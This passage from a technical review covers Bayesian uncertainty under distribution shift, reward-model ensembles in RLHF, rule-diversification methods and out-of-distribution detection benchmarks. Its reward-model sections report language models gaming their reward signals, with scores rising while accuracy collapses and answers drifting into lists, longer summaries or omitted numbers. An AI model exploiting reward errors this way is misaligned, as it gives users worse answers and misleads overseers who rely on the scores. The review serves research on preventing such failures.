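*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of Bayesian and other methods on classification tasks, which measures how a change in the data (distribution shift) affects accuracy and calibration. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, for example, 80% of them are correct. Later researchers cited the comparison as evidence that approximate methods such as dropout and deep ensembles perform well under distribution shift.

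A model can be well calibrated and still fail to detect ambiguity. Suppose a network has learned the weather rule and gives every answer a probability of 99%. Among 1,000 pictures, 990 resemble the training set and 10 show Soviet tanks on cloudy days. The network gets the 990 right and the 10 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set, even though it was equally confident about the ambiguous pictures and the rest.

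Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, showed that approximating the posterior more accurately can give much worse results when test data differ from training data. This casts doubt on the idea that dropout and ensembles work because they approximate the posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes close to the true posterior but is so slow that even small networks took hours on eight powerful processors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a Bayesian version of the ResNet-20 network was over five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version on normal test pictures. But on heavily pixelated ones, it was 44% accurate, while the ordinary version was 69% accurate. When fog or a change in brightness altered images of handwritten digits, one type of Bayesian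 network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

In the digit images, some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights for those pixels have no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior, so each sampled network has random weights for those pixels. If noise later gives 100 of these pixels a value of 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of α, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10α to the input of every unit in the next layer.

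Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which shrinks the unused ones to zero, so the network ignores the edge pixels even when they change. Each member of a deep ensemble does the same, so ensembles avoid the problem too. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training set. The weights found by ordinary training were also available to the Bayesian network, so a missing rule did not cause its failure.

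In one sense the Bayesian network was right, since the training images don't settle whether the edge pixels matter. Ordinary networks do better because they all treat anything constant in training as irrelevant. That works for noise but not for a new, meaningful feature. If the US Army began projecting an identifying mark into a part of the picture that had always been black, every member of an ordinary ensemble would ignore it, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake.

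### Ensembles of reward models

The most relevant test of ensembles has been in training language models, where an optimizer searches for a model's errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Beyond some point, the scores usually keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it resembles the screwdriver problem.

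Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose four models give an answer a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2, the minimum is −2, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. If all five give it a 3, all three methods return 3, even if the answer is bad. The minimum works much like the conservative concept C from MIRI's agenda, since an answer scores well only if every model gives it a high score.

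To measure over-optimization cheaply, Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. It labeled the training data, and in the main experiments they reversed 25% of those labels to imitate human disagreement. The simpler of their two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, optimizing the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted score did not lead to over-optimization, but optimizing the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final answers were about 30% better than those chosen by single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy.

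The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the language model itself. Here the conservative scores reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably worsening the answers. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger and made the answers considerably worse.

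The 2022 paper *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* questions whether an ensemble's diversity adds anything that a single larger model would not. Coste and colleagues provide some evidence that it does for reward models, because ensembles improved results at every size they tried, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But they didn't compare five small models with one model five times as large, which would be the fairest test.

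The human stand-in was also a neural network, so its preferences may have been unusually easy for other networks to learn. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both human-preference tasks.

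An ensemble with different pretraining seeds worked better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a Reddit summarization task, the largest models selected summaries that beat the original language model's 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data scored these comparisons, so it may have had some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to evaluate the results, they again found that ensembles helped but saw more over-optimization after reinforcement learning.

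They then looked for errors that ensembling did not remove, and found five:

- Answers from a helpful assistant turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data had this format, but after training with the ensemble the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became very short.
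- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The lists are the clearest example of inductive ambiguity. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the human data gave little reason to favor them, yet several reward models did. Ensembles tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can push answers far from both that boundary and the training data, where all the members make the same extrapolation errors.

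Pretraining five language models is also expensive. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that ensembles of small trainable add-ons resist over-optimization better than ensembles of output layers. Both designs save money by sharing one pretrained model, but this kind of sharing made the fine-tuning ensembles less diverse.

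### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out mathematically why agreement is weak evidence. Suppose J models score an answer, and the error of model j is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the models and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

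With five models and both variances equal to 1, the variance of the average error is 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If Var(c) rises to 4, that variance rises to 4.2, but the expected disagreement is still 0.8. Adding models reduces only the part of the error that already appears as disagreement.

The scores alone cannot reveal an error that every model shares. If every model scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as for an answer that really is two points better. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer. For open-ended questions, the outside evidence may be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab used two additional reward models as references, and these had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

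In a test with real reward models, four of them reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would reduce error only as much as 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured error against another model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error shared by all the others. In a second test, five models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, so these percentages provide little evidence about stronger systems.

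*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness during training. A language model learned to solve mathematics problems using scores from several evaluators instead of correct answers. Its accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. Using several evaluators made the score smoother than using one, but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

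Disagreement has also been a poor way to choose which questions to ask people. In a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, reward models learned no better from comparisons selected by ensemble disagreement than from comparisons selected at random. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that explanation.

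*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models and found that no single method was best in every case. It did not test them during reinforcement learning, where the shared errors do the most damage. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards, and derives the correction for uncertainty from that distribution instead of choosing between a mean, a minimum and a variance penalty. This is a more principled way to use an uncertainty estimate, but the estimate still has to include the possibility that the answer is bad.

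### Whether better priors would help

A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that this shows the limits of particular priors and approximations. If the posterior gave a reasonable probability to the tank-type rule, the classifier would be unsure about cloudy Soviet tanks, so the task is to find a prior that produces such a posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues offer direct evidence that a better prior can help. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance matrix αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is small. The weights can vary widely in directions where the training inputs vary, but hardly at all in directions where the inputs are constant. The network then learns to ignore unused pixels, much as ordinary training does. The prior made Bayesian networks considerably more accurate on most of the altered images and competitive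 with deep ensembles. However, the Bayesian network was still worse than an ordinary one on photographs with altered contrast, and the experiments covered only small networks.

But a prior that improves accuracy on noisy images can make a classifier worse at noticing ambiguity. In the two-weight tank classifier with brightness recorded as ±10, b equals 10t in every training picture, so the EmpCov prior forces w₂ to be very close to 10w₁. A cloudy Soviet tank then gets a score of about w₁ − 100w₁, which is negative for practically every pair of weights that fits the training data. The probability of "Soviet" falls from 6% to almost zero, because the prior treats the missing combination of tank and weather the same way as noise in an unused pixel.

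Function-space methods put the prior on a rule's outputs rather than on its weights. In the toy example, a designer could give each of the four tank rules a probability of 25%, and the units for brightness would no longer matter. Gaussian processes do this, and Izmailov and colleagues note that Gaussian process regression avoids the failure they found because its average prediction is the same as its most probable one. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that represent how far an input is from the training data, which could catch some of the extreme answers that reward models overrate. These are reasons to try such methods, but they don't show that the methods would find the tank-type rule in real photographs, where nobody can write down the four candidates.

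*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) faces the same difficulty with language models. It infers a posterior over the reward that a model seems to be pursuing, and narrows it in rounds as more data arrive. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the paper warns that weak features can hide the structure of the task and make the reward harder to identify. It suggests priors that learn which features matter, but leaves them to future work. Taylor and colleagues had also called for research on realistic priors in 2016. Without such a prior, the remaining option is to train the models to find different rules, for example by making them disagree on new inputs.

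## Finding the rival rules and asking which one is meant

Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions suggests looking for a second rule by blocking the concept the learner has already found and running the learning algorithm again. If a tank classifier first learns to use brightness and can still fit every label when brightness is blocked, the user could have meant at least two things by the same labeled photographs. The page also suggests generating random examples of the learned concept and checking whether a second system can tell them from the real positives. For a brightness rule, the generated examples would be bright fields of pixels, and the second system could tell the real photographs apart because they contain tanks.

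Nobody can give a neural network a description of the rule it must avoid, so later researchers blocked the rule indirectly by penalizing one model for resembling another.

### Heads that must differ

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own label. Their method, DivDis, needs labeled training examples and a second set of unlabeled images from the place where the classifier will work. It minimizes the sum of three losses:

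- L_xent, computed on the training examples, is low when a head gives the correct labels a high probability.
- L_MI = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)·p(ŷ₂) ), computed on the unlabeled images for each pair of heads, is the mutual information between their predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this loss is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.
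- L_reg = D_KL( p(ŷ) ‖ p(y) ) keeps each head's mix of labels on the unlabeled images close to an expected mix p(y), usually that of the training set. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabeled image the same label.

The designer chooses how much weight to give the second and third losses. After training, a person labels the few unlabeled images on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

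Lee and colleagues ask for independence rather than simple disagreement because two heads can disagree while relying on the same feature. For example, the second head could give the opposite of the first head's answer on every unlabeled image.

Suppose the unlabeled tank photographs contain all four combinations of tank and weather in equal numbers. If both heads learn the weather rule, their mutual information is 1 bit. If one learns the weather rule and the other learns "Soviet if the tank is Soviet or the day is sunny", it is 0.31 bits. If one learns weather and the other learns tank type, it is zero, the lowest value for any pair of the four rules. In that last case, the heads disagree about cloudy Soviet tanks and sunny US ones, and labeling a single photograph of either kind shows which head is right.

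This works only if the unlabeled set contains such pictures. If the unlabeled photographs repeat the old coincidence, the type and weather rules label them identically, and a head can lower L_MI only by mislabeling familiar pictures. One of the heads must also have learned the correct rule. If the "or" rule were correct, the type head and the weather head would each be wrong about one of the unseen combinations. With labels for both combinations, each head would score 50%. The designer should be able to tell from this that neither is right, but DivDis as described just returns the head with the best score.

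Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs in which every training picture of a waterbird has water in the background and every picture of a landbird has land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Using the queries to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the queries helped little when neither model had learned a real rival rule. On Shah and colleagues' stacked digits and vehicles, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ordinary training did no better than guessing. DivDis also reached 90.4% on tumor images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabeled images.

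The results were less impressive on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. DivDis got 55.0% on the worst group, while a competing method got 81.1% when its designers could tune it using group labels. Without those labels, the competing method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

A person can sometimes choose a head without labeling anything new. For one stacked image, a heat map showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This comes close to asking the user which idea they meant, though the user has to recognize it from a highlighted region.

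### Other ways to force a second rule

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the same labels, and for each unlabeled image it also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first:

A = −log( p₁(Soviet)·p₂(US) + p₁(US)·p₂(Soviet) ).

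The penalty is 3.9 if both models give "Soviet" a probability of 99%, and 0.02 if the second model gives it 1% instead. Pagliardini and colleagues considered the case where two features predict the label equally well and the unlabeled data contain only the feature combinations missing from training. They proved that if the first model uses one feature, the best second model uses only the other.

They tried two sources of unlabeled images, one the same as the source of the test images and one different. The table gives the accuracy of whichever of two models did better on validation data.

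| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled images from the test source | D-BAT, unlabeled images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits stacked on clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits stacked on vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumors, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Household objects, new image style | 50.4–51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

The gains are large where a strong shortcut exists and close to zero for the household objects. They can also depend heavily on the choice of unlabeled pictures. In the vehicle experiment, replacing cars and trucks with frogs, cats and other categories removed most of the benefit.

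Pagliardini and colleagues also kept all the models and used their disagreement as a warning, which is closer to what MIRI wanted than picking one model. They trained ensembles of four models on five categories of small photographs. When tested on unfamiliar categories, ordinary ensembles and dropout often gave their answers a probability above 90%, while most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 70%. On familiar categories, D-BAT was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same idea to flag a whole batch of inputs, with classifiers trained to disagree on new samples while still labeling the familiar ones correctly.

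D-BAT can also fail. If the unlabeled tank photographs come from a different camera, the second model can learn to recognize that camera and reverse the weather rule for its photographs. The model then fits the training labels and disagrees with the first model on the unlabeled photographs without learning anything about tanks. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this happens whenever telling the labeled and unlabeled sets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

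An earlier method needs no unlabeled images during training. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) compare models by their input gradients, which show how much each model's output changes when a feature of the input changes slightly. The penalty is the dot product of two models' gradients at each training example. If a tank classifier has the score w₁t + w₂b, where t is tank type and b is brightness, its gradient is (w₁, w₂). Two copies of the weather rule, (0, 1), get a penalty of 1, while the weather rule and the type rule, (1, 0), get a penalty of 0.

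Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, each of which was enough to predict the label. In five runs of 32 ordinary models, every model relied on the handwritten digit and ignored the other three images. With the penalty, some models learned the patterns that ordinary training had missed. Choosing among the models still requires outside information, such as a few labeled examples from the new setting or an expert's inspection. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT so that it doesn't need a separate unlabeled set either.

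### What happened when others ran the methods

When Lee and colleagues implemented Teney's method for Waterbirds-CC, it reached 33.4% on the worst group, slightly below the ordinary ensemble. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, put DivDis and D-BAT through a more thorough test using the published code. Both methods could work, but only in favorable conditions. (Most of this team worked at EPFL in Switzerland, where D-BAT also originated, so the test of DivDis is the more independent one.)

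The two methods need different unlabeled data. DivDis did best when the shortcut gave the right answer on half of the unlabeled images, and D-BAT did best when it was wrong on all of them. Either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on other mixes. The tank example shows why. If the unlabeled set contains only cloudy Soviet and sunny US tanks, the type and weather rules always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 1 bit, so DivDis penalizes the pair it should find, while D-BAT rewards it. If all four combinations of type and weather are present, D-BAT also pushes the second model to disagree with the first on the half that matches the training data, where disagreeing makes it wrong. An engineer who doesn't know the shortcut can't tell which mix the unlabeled photographs contain.

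Benoit and colleagues also found that replacing the best network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more heads or models did not make up for the drop. With a second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether D-BAT trained two models or five.

They give a mathematical reason not to expect much from finding many different rules alone. A class that can represent every labeling allows 2ⁿ ways to label n unseen pictures, and 2n − 1 of them can be chosen so that any two differ on at least half the pictures and none is right on more than half. The tank rules are an example with n = 2. For one cloudy Soviet tank and one sunny US tank, any two of the three wrong rules differ on at least one picture, and none of the three gets both right. A learner could find all three, meet the diversity requirement, and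 still not have the type rule. In practice, the methods succeed with two models because the network's design favors certain rules, and the right one has to be among them.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has pursued the same idea as an approach to AI alignment at the company Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. It is meant to address "model splintering", in which the features behind a concept shift as the world changes.

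Armstrong explains the approach in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. In one example, a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once it can change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face labeled "happy". His group published a benchmark in which the system, on discovering that the expression and the text can differ, has to propose several possible meanings of its reward.

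*CoinRun* reports a test of the group's algorithm, ACE, on the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. After ordinary training, ACE explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It compared these with the training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each reward and picked the coin, which gave the agent one bit of information. After 100,000 more time steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

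A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two rewards without asking anyone which was meant, and it got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Averaging suits this game because an agent can usually collect the coin and then go to the end. It would not help someone who has to act on a label of "Soviet" or "US".

This is the closest published result to the behavior MIRI described, since the system found both readings of its goal and asked a person an easy question about them. However, the test covered only one game, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, we can't tell how many of those misses come from a faulty idea of the goal and how many from poor play. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it derives the two candidates, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

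### How many questions it takes

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels, can need few labels once the candidate rules are known. If there are 1,000 possible brightness thresholds, always asking about the middle of the remaining range finds the right one in 10 questions. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so a million rules take at least 20 questions. But choosing the questions carefully doesn't help with the class described earlier in which exactly one input is positive, because each "no" eliminates only one candidate.

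Choosing between two heads is much easier. DivDis needed one label for the stacked digits and vehicles, and with four labels it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Labels for randomly chosen images are less informative, because the heads agree on many of them. By a standard bound, if the best of N heads is more accurate than every other by Δ, then

m = (2/Δ²) ln((N − 1)/δ)

random labels identify it with probability at least 1 − δ. For a gap of 50 percentage points and 99% confidence, that is 37 labels for two heads and 61 for twenty. So extra candidates cost few extra questions, and the hard part is finding the right candidate in the first place.

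For small tables of data, a learner can keep nearly all the candidate rules. *STAND* (Weitekamp and Koedinger, 2024) starts from decision trees, which classify an example by a series of tests on its features. When several tests are equally good, an ordinary algorithm picks one arbitrarily, while STAND keeps them all and merges branches that select the same training examples. If some candidates accept a new example and others reject it, its label will eliminate one group, so STAND can estimate how much it would learn from each possible question.

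Weitekamp and Koedinger designed STAND for people who teach a program by demonstration, and report that these users usually produce important edge cases only by accident. That is a good reason for the system to look for those cases itself. But the method is meant for small sets of examples with predefined, noiseless features, and Weitekamp and Koedinger expect merging branches to be of little use on large, noisy datasets.

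### Which ambiguities deserve a question

Even a system that could find every rival rule would have to decide which ones to ask about. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns human values from labeled examples and spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest long before it asks whether the happy-looking, human-shaped things need to have brains.

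Armstrong's work suggests a partial answer. In the AXRP interview, he describes a task in which each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros are labeled "zero" and two ones are labeled "one". People see two features that predict the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts it, so there are hundreds of features. Unlabeled images narrow them down. If the system often sees a zero above a one in these images, it can usefully ask whether the top or the bottom digit matters, and it need not ask about curves that always occur together.

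This removes many pointless questions, but it doesn't rank the rest by importance. In Soares's example, windless days are common and lifelike animatronic dolls are rare. A system that ranked ambiguities by how often they arise in unlabeled data would ask about the wind before the dolls.

Soares proposes studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for a compact criterion that picks out the relevant ambiguities. He also notes that a system with a good model of its operators may already have the information to infer that they care more about brains than breezes. The difficulty is making it use that information correctly. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications, so the real problem is motivation. The reply is that a system still learning by induction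 what a "user" is and what a user "wants" can't rely on having already solved that problem. Easier inferences could guide harder ones, but someone would have to work out how far to trust the easier ones.

### Whether a finite set of labels could be enough

Another objection is that no method can extract information that the training data never contained. It arises in ontology identification, the problem of finding what a label refers to within a system's own model of the world. In Soares's example, programmers use an atomic description of the world to train a system to make diamond. If the system later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it has to work out that a nucleus with six protons corresponds to carbon in the training data.

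An automatic method can't guarantee that it will always extend a set of correct labels safely unless it gets information about the user from somewhere besides the labeled data. Such a guarantee would mean that the method never wrongly says "yes" and always finds at least one new case where "yes" is correct, as long as any remain. Users could add each new case to the labeled data and run the method again, and with finitely many possible cases, this would eventually identify every positive one. Starting from photographs of ordinary tanks, the method would therefore settle whether a vehicle with a Soviet hull and an American turret counts as Soviet. But the answer depends on why the user wants to know, which the photographs don't show.

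For ambiguity identification, the obvious reply is that the learner can ask. It only has to notice that the labels don't settle how to classify the hybrid tank, and the answer supplies the missing information. A system that cannot ask might give up the guarantee of always finding one more case, call the hybrid ambiguous, and use only plans that involve ordinary tanks.

Both replies assume that the learner can tell which cases are settled. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that a car painted a new color is trivially still a car. But a repainted tank may have changed sides. A learner that has never seen a repainted car or tank needs to know something about what people use the two concepts for before it can tell which change it should ask about.

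## Scoring inputs as out-of-distribution

Searching for a second rule takes extra training, and the results depend heavily on the unlabeled pictures. Another method takes less computation. It starts with a finished classifier and computes one number for each new input to estimate whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different source than the training data. If the number is on the wrong side of a threshold, the system abstains or asks a person. Researchers call these numbers post-hoc scores because engineers can add them after training.

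*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), published the same year as MIRI's agenda. Hundreds of papers followed, so out-of-distribution detection is probably the best-tested family of methods that might help with inductive ambiguity.

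### Four scores

A classifier with K classes first computes a number for each class, the logit f_k(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring an input by its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. This works to some extent because the MSP tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The score is informative only as a comparison between inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that on its own it is a misleading measure of confidence, since it is often high for wrong answers and novel inputs too.

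Softmax also discards information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so MSP depends on the gaps between the logits and not on their size. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), keeps the size:

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) ).

Suppose one photograph gets the logits 10 and 8, and another gets 4 and 2. Both have an MSP of 0.88 because the gap between the logits is the same, but their energies are about −10.1 and −4.1. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains that familiar inputs tend to have lower energies, so by this measure the second photograph is more likely to be out-of-distribution. The energy equals log(MSP) minus the largest logit, so for a confident answer it is close to the negative of the largest logit.

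Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, usually the list of numbers e(x) that its second-to-last layer computes for an input. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training set, and a covariance matrix S that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation:

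M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a value 5 units from the average adds 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25 for the second.

This works best if each class forms a single, roughly bell-shaped cloud. Nearest-neighbor distance doesn't need that assumption. It is the distance from e(x) to the k-th closest training example,

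D_k(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍k₎)‖,

where x₍k₎ is that example. The price is that the system has to store the features of the training set and search them for every new input.

### Choosing and reading a threshold

Engineers usually have many familiar inputs but no sample of the novel ones that will arrive later. They therefore set the threshold using held-out familiar inputs, often so that 95% of them pass. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that also pass at that threshold. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

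Suppose 1,000 of a deployed system's 1,000,000 inputs are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs flags the other 5% of 999,000, which makes 49,950 false alarms. If FPR95 is 50%, the detector also misses 500 of the 1,000 novel inputs, and only about one in every hundred inputs it flags is novel. Accepting 99.9% of familiar inputs would reduce the false alarms to 999, but the detector would then miss at least 500 novel inputs and probably many more. This detector meets neither of MIRI's goals for a learner, which were to ask rarely and to make no significant mistakes.

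Researchers also use the name FPR@95 for a different measurement. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats novel inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. If that share were 50%, the detector in the illustration would catch 950 novel inputs and raise 499,500 false alarms.

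### Results on OpenOOD

The OpenOOD benchmark lets researchers compare detectors on the same data. Its first version, described in *OpenOOD* (2022), divides novel images into two groups. Near-OOD images show new classes but otherwise resemble the training images, while far-OOD images also differ in obvious ways such as style. For example, if a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, then small photographs of apples and bottles are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

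Version 1.5 tested nearly 40 methods, reported much more extensive results on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and added a 200-class subset. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of five post-hoc scores. ASH, a more recent method, modifies the network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
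|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No score is best on every dataset. ASH comes first on ImageNet-1K and last on CIFAR-10, and Mahalanobis distance is not far above guessing on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on altered copies of the images. Every score in the table does worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. For ImageNet this is partly by definition, because Zhang and colleagues assigned test sets to the two groups based on how hard they were for detectors.

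Researchers still use OpenOOD version 1.5. *AOE* (2026) lists the same 88.0% AUROC for MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 48%. If *AOE* follows OpenOOD's definition of FPR95, MSP has to flag almost half of the familiar images to catch 95% of the novel ones, despite its respectable AUROC.

The scores also react to changes that don't matter. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, blurred, restyled or newly collected images of the 1,000 classes count as familiar, since a blurry dog is still a dog. MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K then falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lose more than ten percentage points. A tank classifier with such a detector would often ask about tanks in fog when it could have labeled them correctly. (Zhang and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors.)

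### Familiar objects in the "novel" test sets

Some apparent failures were errors in the tests. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of its 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
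| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Places, for example, included a hayfield category, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the familiar object was in the background. One photograph in the survey showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A strong network recognized the oranges with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was credited with detecting a novel input.

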